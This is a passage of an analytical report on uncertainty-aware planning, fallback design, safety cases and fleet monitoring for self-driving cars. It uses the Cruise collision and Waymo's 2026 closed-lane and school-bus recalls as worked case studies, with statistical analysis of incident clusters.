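where $\tau(t)$ is the vehicle's planned position at time $t$ and $O_q$ is the uncertain region that object $q$ occupies. If $\eta$ is 99%, the planner may accept at most a 1% chance of hitting that object.

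Checking this probability for every path takes too long in real time, so Chen and colleagues enlarge each object by a margin and have the planner avoid the enlarged shape. They choose the margin so that the position errors in the two horizontal directions both stay within it with probability $\eta$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the margin is 0.9 m for a probability of 95% and 2.0 m if an error may exceed it only one time in a million.

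The second margin is only about twice as wide because the tails of a bell curve fall off so quickly. Real errors may not follow that curve. If the software places one object in 1,000 a full lane away from its true position, or about 3.5 m, the 2.0 m margin fails at least once in 1,000 objects instead of once in a million. (Prediction sets, from an earlier section, take the margin from recorded errors instead.)

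Chen and colleagues checked their uncertainty estimates on KITTI. Position errors averaged almost four times as large in the most uncertain group of objects as in the least uncertain group. But the correlation for individual objects was only 0.41, so a narrow margin gives little assurance about any single object.

Wide margins can also leave the planner without a path. In one simulated test, a vehicle that relied only on its onboard software never got past a turn, because its margins around a doghouse and an unfamiliar truck left too little room.

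### Planning for the worst prediction

Another rule uses the disagreement within an ensemble. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, generate a set of candidate paths $\tau_k$ and calculate the cost $C$ of each path under every network's prediction $p_m$. The cost includes discomfort, travel time and sideways offset, and is infinite if the path leads to a collision. The planner then chooses

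$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau_k}\,\max_{m}\; C(\tau_k, p_m)$$

which is the path whose worst cost is lowest. If two of four networks predict that a cyclist will turn left and the other two predict that the cyclist will go straight on, the chosen path has to be safe in both cases. Where the networks agree, the planner behaves like an ordinary one, so it is cautious mainly in scenes where training data were sparse. Even with ten networks, Zhou and colleagues' planner ran ten times a second.

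The rule can be used without estimating how likely each prediction is to be right, but it covers only the futures that at least one network predicts, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the networks share. If every candidate path collides in at least one prediction, all the costs are infinite and the planner can't rank the paths.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. It takes probabilities into account but gives more weight to rare, severe outcomes than an ordinary average does.

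Suppose a grey shape lies ahead. Keeping speed costs 100 with a probability of 0.001 and otherwise nothing, while slowing down always costs 1:

| Rule | Keep speed | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 1 | Keep speed |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 10 | 1 | Slow down |
| Mean of the worst 1%, with the probability underestimated tenfold | 1 | 1 | Either |

The collision makes up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the mean of that 1% is 10. As long as the collision is rarer than the chosen share of outcomes, CVaR equals the average cost over all outcomes divided by that share. At 1%, the planner therefore acts as if the collision were 100 times as likely as estimated. It slows down when the estimated probability exceeds one in 10,000, whereas a planner that uses the average cost slows down only when it exceeds one in 100.

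This gives the planner a large safety factor, but any error in the tail estimate carries over to the rule's result. A tenfold underestimate removes the whole advantage in the example, and a twentyfold one makes the planner keep its speed. For an open-class event, the model may give the harmful outcome a probability of zero, which is still zero after multiplying by 100.

### Adjusting the safety constraints

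In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined CVaR with an ensemble and tested the result in Highway-Env, a simple traffic simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to cross intersections that have no traffic lights. Five networks estimate the distribution of future rewards for each action, and the policy favours actions with the best average over the worst 25% of outcomes. A safety filter then changes the action as little as necessary to keep a distance from vehicles and road edges. It enforces this distance more strictly when the networks' uncertainty is higher.

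In ordinary simulated traffic, the versions performed as follows:

| Version | Reached the destination | Collision or other violation | Froze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable constraints | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| No safety filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Fixed constraints | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% |

With fixed constraints, the vehicle stood still in most runs but had as many violations as the adjustable version. The fixed constraints evidently didn't suit this traffic, which may exaggerate the benefit of adjusting them. In left turns through denser traffic, the adjustable version reached its destination in 86.3% of runs and had a violation in 7.9%. These violation rates are far too high for a real road, so the study is useful mainly for comparing planning rules.

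The choice of 25% limits how much the policy can respond to rare events, because they count only four times as much as in an ordinary average. In the grey-shape example, keeping speed would have a cost of 0.4, which is still lower than the cost of slowing down. The networks also describe each distribution by just 32 points. If these are evenly spaced, the lowest lies at about the 1.6% level, so a collision with a probability of 0.1% would hardly affect the estimate. When Li and colleagues averaged over a very small share of outcomes instead, the policy treated normal traffic as hazardous and froze.

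The filter is designed to be looser than its standard setting whenever uncertainty is below the 95th percentile, apart from a separate correction for modelling errors. If all five networks agree on a wrong answer, the estimated uncertainty is low, so the filter gives the policy more freedom in a situation where it should be more restrictive.

The only unseen case was one run in which three crashed cars blocked the intersection. Uncertainty rose, and the vehicle braked, drove slowly around the cars and reached its destination. One success is weak evidence. The scene was also a tail event rather than an open-class one, because cars had appeared throughout the policy's training.

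End-to-end models can use uncertainty in a similar way. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, give each point on an internal map a score

$$S = p\,(1-H) + 0.5H$$

where $p$ is the probability that the vehicle can drive there and $H$ is the entropy in bits. A path is rated by its lowest score, and the planner discards any path that crosses an area classed as off the road. For $p = 0.9$, the score is 0.71, which makes the planner more careful. But for $p = 0.1$, it is 0.29, so uncertainty also makes probable non-road look better.

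Adding uncertainty estimates raised the overall driving score from 66.6 to 69.2 on difficult recorded scenes, in which other traffic doesn't react to the vehicle. This is a real improvement in murky or distant parts of a scene, but the model estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, so the result is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar objects.

### Asking an expert during training

A driving policy's uncertainty can also determine when it learns from a better driver. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the CARLA simulator to control a car's acceleration from camera and lidar data. When the policy's epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values, a rule-based driver takes over for up to five steps. The policy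 must then drive without advice for five steps.

The expert is available only during training, when it has access to the true positions of all vehicles. The researchers tested the policy without the expert at three intersections that were not in the training data. In fairly dense traffic, the success rate was 74%, compared with 67% for a policy trained without advice. In the densest traffic, the rates were 61% and 55%. Results varied by about 3 to 7 percentage points between runs, so the gains are plausible but not large.

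How long the expert drives seems to matter. Advice given one step at a time brought no clear gain, probably because a single correction doesn't show a whole manoeuvre. Allowing advice for up to 75% of the training steps made the policy worse than training without an expert.

Abouelazm and colleagues also used uncertainty after training, making the car brake to a stop when aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of its values on a validation set. This raised the success rate in fairly dense traffic from 74% to 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test intersections had new layouts but the same kinds of traffic as in training, so the study doesn't show how the policy would react to an unknown object.

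### Reasoning only when it would change the plan

Large vision-language models may recognise an object that the onboard software can't, but they are slow and often run on a remote computer. Chen and colleagues' system, SIGMA, calls such a model only when the answer is likely to improve the plan. It works in four steps:

1. Plan a path around the objects as the onboard software cautiously represents them, and record its cost.
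2. Sample other plausible versions of the scene and plan a path through each.
3. Calculate the average percentage by which these plans are cheaper than the first. This is the *expected planning gain*.
4. Call the remote model if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of asking, and if the answer should arrive before the vehicle reaches the object.

Suppose the cautious plan has a penalty of 10, and there is an even chance that the vehicle could safely take a path with a penalty of 6. Learning whether that path is safe before choosing would reduce the expected penalty to 8, a gain of 20%. If the unknown object is on the far pavement and the vehicle would take the same path in every version of the scene, the gain is zero, however uncertain the object's class.

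Chen and colleagues ran their driving tests only in CARLA. On a 110 m route with two cones, a barrier and a rubbish bin that the onboard detector had not learned, SIGMA made two remote calls, while a system that called at fixed intervals made four. In another test, SIGMA overtook an unfamiliar truck, while the other system stayed behind it, and SIGMA finished 26.2% sooner. In the hardest setting, they report a success rate more than 6% higher than the next-best system's, which is probably a difference of two runs out of 30.

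The unknown objects were new only to the onboard detector. The researchers had trained the remote detector on all 49 of the simulator's object categories, so the test didn't include any object that neither detector had learned. In test images, the onboard detector flagged only 61% of the unknown objects, which came from six new categories. If it misclassifies an unknown object as a familiar one with high confidence, it may never call the remote detector.

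The planning gain formula is also better at removing needless caution than at finding a danger that the vehicle has underestimated. If the true scene is more dangerous than the cautious version, the correct plan scores worse, so the calculated gain is negative and the system doesn't send a query.

### Setting the alarm threshold

An alarm needs a threshold above which the vehicle acts. If a missed hazard costs $M$, a needless stop costs $N$ and stopping always prevents the harm, the vehicle should stop when the probability of a hazard exceeds

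$$p^* = \frac{N}{N+M}$$

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, this threshold is about 0.1%. A needless slowdown is usually less harmful than a needless stop, so slowing down can have a lower threshold.

Most detectors produce a score rather than a reliable probability. Engineers can then compare the total cost at different settings. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 doubtful objects, a missed hazard costs 1,000 and a needless stop costs 1:

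| Hazards caught | Harmless objects flagged | Cost if 100 are hazards | Cost if 10 are hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 21,000 | 20,100 |
| 95% | 5% | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| 80% | 1% | 21,000 | 3,000 |

The middle setting minimizes loss if 100 of the objects are hazards, and the last setting minimizes it if only ten are. If there are 100 hazards but engineers estimate ten, they would choose the last setting and incur about twice the necessary loss. The calculation also requires the share of hazards that the detector catches, and for open-class events both numbers are largely guesses.

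The two reinforcement-learning studies base their thresholds on percentiles of uncertainty, not on the consequences of errors. A car that stopped whenever its uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of the validation set would stop at about one decision in ten on similar data, whether missing a hazard meant a scratched bumper or a death.

### Choosing a fallback

When a vehicle can't continue safely, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which it has usually stopped, either in its lane or at the roadside. It may be able to avoid stopping by slowing down or asking a remote human for help.

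| Response | Best suited to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | An object that may become clearer as the vehicle approaches | Fast traffic close behind |
| Stop in lane | A scene in which any movement might hurt someone | A rear-end collision, or a blocked fire engine |
| Pull over | A breakdown with a clear space at the roadside | An undetected person or object in the way |
| Ask a remote human | A puzzling scene in which the vehicle can wait | A late answer, a lost connection or a wrong instruction |

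Slowing down early keeps the other responses available. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 4 m from 30 km/h. Remote help is much too slow for a sudden hazard. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 140 m during a ten-second wait, so it has to slow down or stop before the answer arrives. The person helping remotely also depends largely on the vehicle's own cameras and may not see what the cameras missed.

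### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

According to Cruise's November 2023 recall filing with NHTSA, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. In a technical report that Cruise published in January 2024, the engineering firm Exponent found that a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs after the impact, but the software did not classify or track her.

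Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it was the most dangerous available response after this collision. The threshold formula shows why pulling over needed much stronger evidence here. If the harm from staying put is 1 and the harm from moving with a person underneath is 10,000, the vehicle should move only if the chance that someone is there is below about one in 10,000. An estimate that low isn't justified when the vehicle has just hit a person and its software has lost track of her.

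Cruise estimated in its filing that, without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one per 10 million miles, a 5-million-mile test would have a 61% chance of not revealing the fault. Engineers could have looked for it by staging different collisions and checking what the vehicle did next, but only if they had thought of this combination.

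### When many vehicles call for help at once

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when a whole fleet uses it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo says its vehicles treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote human to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

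A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. About four people are busy answering requests on average, so a staff of ten seems ample. During a power cut, each vehicle asks three times an hour, so the fleet initially makes 50 requests a minute, while the staff can answer only 20. The queue grows until about 600 vehicles are waiting for half an hour each, and it stops growing only because waiting vehicles make no new requests.

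The staffing plan fails because it treats requests for help as independent, although the vehicles share the same software. A needless stop also does more harm during the power cut, since each stopped vehicle blocks others and may delay an emergency crew. A threshold that suits an ordinary day can therefore be much too cautious when many vehicles need help.

Ranking the requests can reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues propose first serving those with the largest expected net benefit per second of response time, and ignoring any that staff can't answer before the deadline. They report no test with several vehicles, and their measure covers the benefit to the requesting vehicle but not to the traffic behind it. Ranking also doesn't increase the number of requests staff can answer.

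Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet. It also planned to send its vehicles information about ongoing power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. Sending this information to every vehicle can prevent thousands of separate requests. But if it is wrong, for example because some signals are working again, the whole fleet may make the same mistake.

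## Deciding on release and checking the estimate in service

A developer has to use the separate estimates of crash risk, simulated failures, unseen hazards and detection to decide whether to let the vehicle drive without a person at the wheel, and then check in service whether that decision was right. This second step was tested publicly in 2026, when Waymo's robotaxis kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall meant to stop them.

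### Combining the estimates in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, for example that a fleet will seriously injure fewer people per million miles than human drivers do in the same city. Narrower claims support it, and each needs its own evidence. One might be that the vehicle brakes in time when another car cuts in, and another that it stops for objects it cannot identify. Reviewers can then dispute one claim at a time, which is hard to do with a single risk figure.

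Multiplying the estimated failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose a vehicle meets one unusual event per 1,000 km, and 12% of these events are of a new kind. In 10% of the new events the planner chooses a dangerous action, in 10% the anomaly detector raises no alarm, and in 10% a remote human would fail to correct the mistake. If these failures are independent, all three coincide in one new event out of 1,000, or once per 8.3 million km.

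Now suppose that 2% of the new events involve an object that the cameras can barely see, and that all three safeguards fail in those events. Each safeguard can still fail in 10% of new events overall, so testing them separately would give the same results. But all three would fail together in just over 2% of new events, or about once per 400,000 km, which is 20 times as often as before.

Without evidence on how often the safeguards fail together, engineers can be sure only that all three fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails, which in this example is once per 83,000 km. In a cautious safety case, they start from that rate and claim a lower one only where they have staged unusual events and recorded which safeguards failed at the same time.

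Shared data cause a similar problem. A developer may use one driving log to build the simulator's traffic, calibrate the prediction regions and estimate the missing mass. If the log contains no snow, all three results will be too optimistic for snow, so their agreement is not evidence that they are accurate there. The chance of error also grows with the number of claims. A developer with a 5% chance of being wrong about each of three claims can have up to a 15% chance of being wrong about at least one.

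Developers have little direct evidence about $R_{\text{unlisted}}$, the risk from scenarios missing from the catalogue. They have to argue indirectly, from the vehicle's general competence, the limits of its ODD and a promise to watch for surprises after release.

### What the standards and UN rules require

The main documents differ in legal force and in how much they cover:

| Document | Status | What it requires or advises on unknown hazards |
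|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard, published in 2022 | Show that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitor vehicles in the field |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Technical specification, published in 2025, which ranks below a full standard | Guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems, including the safety case |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary American standard, third edition from 2023 | A safety case that addresses unknowns, with indicators that would expose a false claim |
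| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021, for automated lane keeping only | No unreasonable risk, with an audit of the developer's safety process |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A UN working party agreed the text in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote in June | A safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring and reporting in service |

Like ISO 21448, the other documents provide no way to measure this risk. All of them call instead for a credible argument and a process for catching mistakes. That is probably the most a standard can require at present, but it means two competent assessors can read the same safety case and disagree about whether it is good enough.

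American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the UN regulations do not bind Waymo in the United States. The federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after release, through investigations and recalls, while a state such as California can attach conditions to a driverless permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that let it restrict one part of a fleet's operation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

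### Monitoring a fleet in service

Serious crashes are rare and reveal a problem only after it has caused harm, so developers also track *leading indicators*, which can worsen before anyone is hurt. Examples include near misses, traffic violations, requests for remote help, and objects that the vehicle missed but slower software later found in the recordings. UL 4600 calls a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case a *safety performance indicator*. If the measurement crosses its limit, the claim is false or at least in doubt.

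Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its whole fleet enters a closed lane at most once a month on average. If the claim is true and the entries are independent, the chance is at most 8% for three or more entries in a month and 0.4% for five or more. The developer could investigate at three and restrict driving at five. It should choose these limits before release, because after an incident it is easy to find reasons not to count it.

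Developers can count *surprises* per mile, meaning events that no scenario in their catalogue describes. If a fleet records 12 surprises in its first million miles, 6 in the second and 2 in the third, most of the hazards are probably common enough to find. If it records 12, 11 and 12, the distribution of hazards may have a heavy tail, with many rare types still unseen. The count misses hazards that the vehicle never detected, which the developer may first learn about from the police or a video.

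When an indicator crosses its limit, narrowing the ODD is usually the quickest response. According to a recall acknowledgement from NHTSA, after Waymo's cars entered flooded roads in spring 2026, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, before it had a software remedy. Narrowing the ODD works only when the vehicle or its operators can tell where the danger is. Operators can map planned roadworks in advance, for example, but not a closure that a highway patrol officer improvises.

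A recall is a formal filing about a defect and its remedy. For a robotaxi the remedy is often a software update, so a recalled car may stay in service throughout. Suspending a service, or only its freeway trips, makes sense when the fault can kill someone and the company cannot predict which trips will trigger it.

### Releasing a vehicle before its risk is known

Koopman and Wagner accept that developers will have to decide on release without enough crash data to be confident. They propose *positive trust balance* as an alternative to a purely statistical comparison with human drivers. It bases the decision on a practicable amount of testing, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to use feedback from the field. Developers can release with less statistical confidence than a positive risk balance would require, but they must monitor more strictly and act on what they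 find.

One objection to release is that pedestrians and other drivers bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it. This risk differs from the one society accepts from newly licensed drivers, because a software fault affects every car in the fleet, while a novice's bad habit affects only one.

Feedback can also arrive too late. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week with a fault that kills once per 100 million miles would run for about 25 weeks, on average, before the first death revealed the fault. Monitoring helps mainly with faults that cause many harmless incidents for each serious one.

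Safety culture is hard for outsiders to assess too, since a careless company can write the same procedures as a careful one. Regulators would have to judge it by what the company does when an indicator crosses its limit.

Others would object that the proposal asks for too much. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. At its mid-2026 mileage, that is about 0.8 fewer serious crashes a week, so keeping such a fleet off the road would lead to more injuries. This is a good argument against stopping a whole service for a fault in one part of it, but a weak one for keeping cars on freeways, because the benchmark covers only surface streets.

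### Waymo's closed-lane incidents

Waymo began freeway rides for the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The following year went like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp-closure signs and enters a planned work zone in Phoenix |
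| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars the cars from its freeways |
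| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

The dates up to June come from the filing that Waymo amended on 2 July and NHTSA published. In both spring episodes, the company's Field Safety Committee met within a day of the main cluster and restricted freeway driving, so the monitoring was fast. After April, Waymo made operational changes to improve its cars' awareness of freeway closures, but seven cars then entered closed lanes in another city.

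The June update was meant to make the software better at recognising roadworks, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the counts of eight and three from the November filing, which covers 4,488 vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo changed where its cars could drive in order to limit the risk, and the last three entries came three days later, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* Also on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break.

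*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV dates the entry of three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, but the three cars in the filing entered on 9 November. These may be different events or one event with a wrong date. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* also describes the Burlingame entries as separate occasions. The difference matters for the calculation below.

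### How unlikely the clusters would be by chance

The filing lists 13 entries in the 188 days from the start of public freeway service to 18 May, an average of 0.07 a day. From 1 October to 6 November the average was 0.22 a day. If entries were independent, the Poisson formula would give these chances:

| Cluster | Chance on a given day | Chance of at least one such day |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more, 19 April | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 430,000 over 188 days |
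| Seven or more, 18 May | 1 in 700 billion | 1 in 4 billion over 188 days |
| Three or more, 9 November | 1 in 700 | 6% over 40 days |

The filing refers to "other events" without listing them, so the true average for the spring may have been higher. But even at the autumn rate, the chance of seeing a day with seven entries over the period would be only about one in 1.5 million, so independence is clearly the wrong assumption for the spring.

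The November cluster is much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a day like it in about one in 17 such periods. If the DMV's date is right and three of the earlier eight entries also fell on one day, the probability of two such days occurring by chance is about one in 600.

The cars share software, so if one mistakes a gap between two cones for an open lane, the next will probably do the same. A shared work zone exposes many cars to the same gap, because the cones stay in place for hours while cars from the fleet keep driving past. The filing does not give the location of each entry, so some of the seven may have involved different closures on the same night.

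One car's mistake can also lead others to repeat it. In April 2024, a Waymo pulled over in a coned-off area by a San Francisco on-ramp, and other vehicles followed it into the closure, including some with human drivers. Six Waymos got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo then rerouted its other cars.

That response shows how operators can limit a cluster. If a car passes a misleading closure every ten minutes and staff take an hour to notice the first entry, about six more cars will follow. If the first entry immediately closed that stretch of road to the whole fleet, there would be one or two. This would reduce the danger to the road crew even if the software got no better at interpreting cones.

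Dependence also makes the estimated rate much less certain. If the 13 entries were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about half to 1.7 times the observed rate. But they fell on only three days. If each day counts as one event, the 95% interval for the rate of such days runs from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it.

The same correction applies to successes. Suppose 50 cars pass each of 1,000 closures without entering any. If all 50,000 passes were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.006% on the chance of an entry per pass. If every car reacts to a given closure in the same way, there were only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit is 0.3% per closure.

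### How much driving would show that a fix works

Waymo reported in June that its fleet was driving 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it drove about 21 million miles between 1 October and 6 November, and eight incidents over that distance is one per 2.6 million miles. By the rule of three, a new release would need about 8 million miles without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its incident rate was lower, and about 79 million to show a tenfold improvement.

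Most of those miles were probably on city streets, where a car cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so only freeway miles should count. If a tenth of the total were freeway miles (a hypothetical share), the fleet would need about 800,000 clean freeway miles for the weaker claim and 8 million for the stronger one. In normal service, that would take two weeks and 20 weeks, respectively.

A suspended service collects miles far more slowly. Kelety reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. If these cars drove 50,000 freeway miles a week, collecting enough miles would take 16 weeks for the weaker claim and three years for the stronger one. Engineers would also have to work out what the software would have done each time a driver took over. Staged closures would produce many more encounters per mile, but only with arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles that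 someone had thought to set up.

Clustering increases the distance again, and the June recall shows by how much. If the update had changed nothing, the 13 spring entries could as easily have happened after it as before. The chance that all of them would fall in the first 188 days, with none in the next $d$ days, is

$$\left(\frac{188}{188+d}\right)^{13}$$

assuming the same freeway mileage each day. This drops to 5% after 49 clean days. But if there were really only three independent events, the exponent is 3, and the fleet needs 322 clean days.

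The November recall covers incidents from 1 October onward, starting 98 days after Waymo began returning to freeways. If no car entered a closed lane in those 98 days, the update would have passed the test that assumes independence well before 1 October, but would have been less than a third of the way through the test that allows for clustering. Eight incidents followed in the next 37 days. A summer without incidents could have resulted from a better release, fewer confusing closures or the gradual return to service, and there would not yet have been enough data to distinguish these explanations.

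### The school-bus fix

The same question applies to Waymo's earlier recall for school buses, which involved a different fault. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The system sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

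An update to prediction had made an existing courtesy feature dangerous. Tests of prediction accuracy alone might not have revealed the danger, because it came from how another part of the system used the new predictions.

Monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, within days of the release reaching most of the fleet. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so it drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

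Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles. Less than two weeks of driving without a citation would have shown some improvement. But the Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Waymo still said that month that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance", as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

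On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The behaviour had therefore continued, but its rate per mile may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks and 18 million miles before the fix. If the fleet averaged 3 million miles a week over the following year, it drove about 150 million miles, or eight times as far. The rate would then have fallen by a factor of almost eight if slightly more than half of the incidents came after the fix, but not at all if 90% did. The agency's notice does not give the actual share.

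Miles are a poor denominator here too, because school buses don't run in the summer holidays. Ten weeks without a violation from June to August would be almost no evidence that the fix works. Encounters with stopped school buses would be a much better denominator, and Waymo could count them from its logs.

### The hand-signal recall

The other recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filing, describes a collision on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped when an officer waved it to a stop, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

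An anomaly detector would probably not have helped, because an officer, a junction and passing cars are all familiar. The car needed to keep following the officer's instruction after the officer disappeared from view. Now that engineers know of this scenario, it has moved from Area 3 of ISO 21448 to Area 2, and they can easily stage it, for example by driving a bus between the officer and the car.

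Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, four months after the collision. It finished on 6 November, according to the Reuters report *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times. The report says Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

### What Waymo and the regulators say

The DMV found that Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

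Waymo replied that the closed-lane entries caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology. It also suspended freeway rides in every market, which California could not have ordered.

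The absence of injuries offers limited reassurance. The two filings list 24 closed-lane incidents, all harmless, but that record is still consistent with a chance of up to about 12% that the next will end in a collision. The word "isolated" also doesn't fit the spring entries, 12 of which happened on two days. Waymo's broader claim, that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, may well still be true. Work zones are a small part of all driving, so a fleet can have an excellent average safety record while being dangerous to road crews.

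Outside experts supported the ban but disagreed on its wider meaning. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco thinks the data still show automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers, but that they often cannot understand context. It also reports that Koopman welcomed firmer action by the regulator. According to Clubic, Koopman suggests that Waymo's move to end-to-end AI explains why the cars mishandle details such as a gap between cones. This is plausible, but in its June filing Waymo mentions only a failure to recognise the work zone or a wrong ranking of hazards, and either could also happen in a modular system.

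California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV has not said publicly how many closures the cars must handle correctly, or how low their rate of entering closures must be. Without driverless miles on California freeways, Waymo will have to rely on evidence from supervised driving, staged closures and simulation, and the DMV will have to judge the assumptions behind each.
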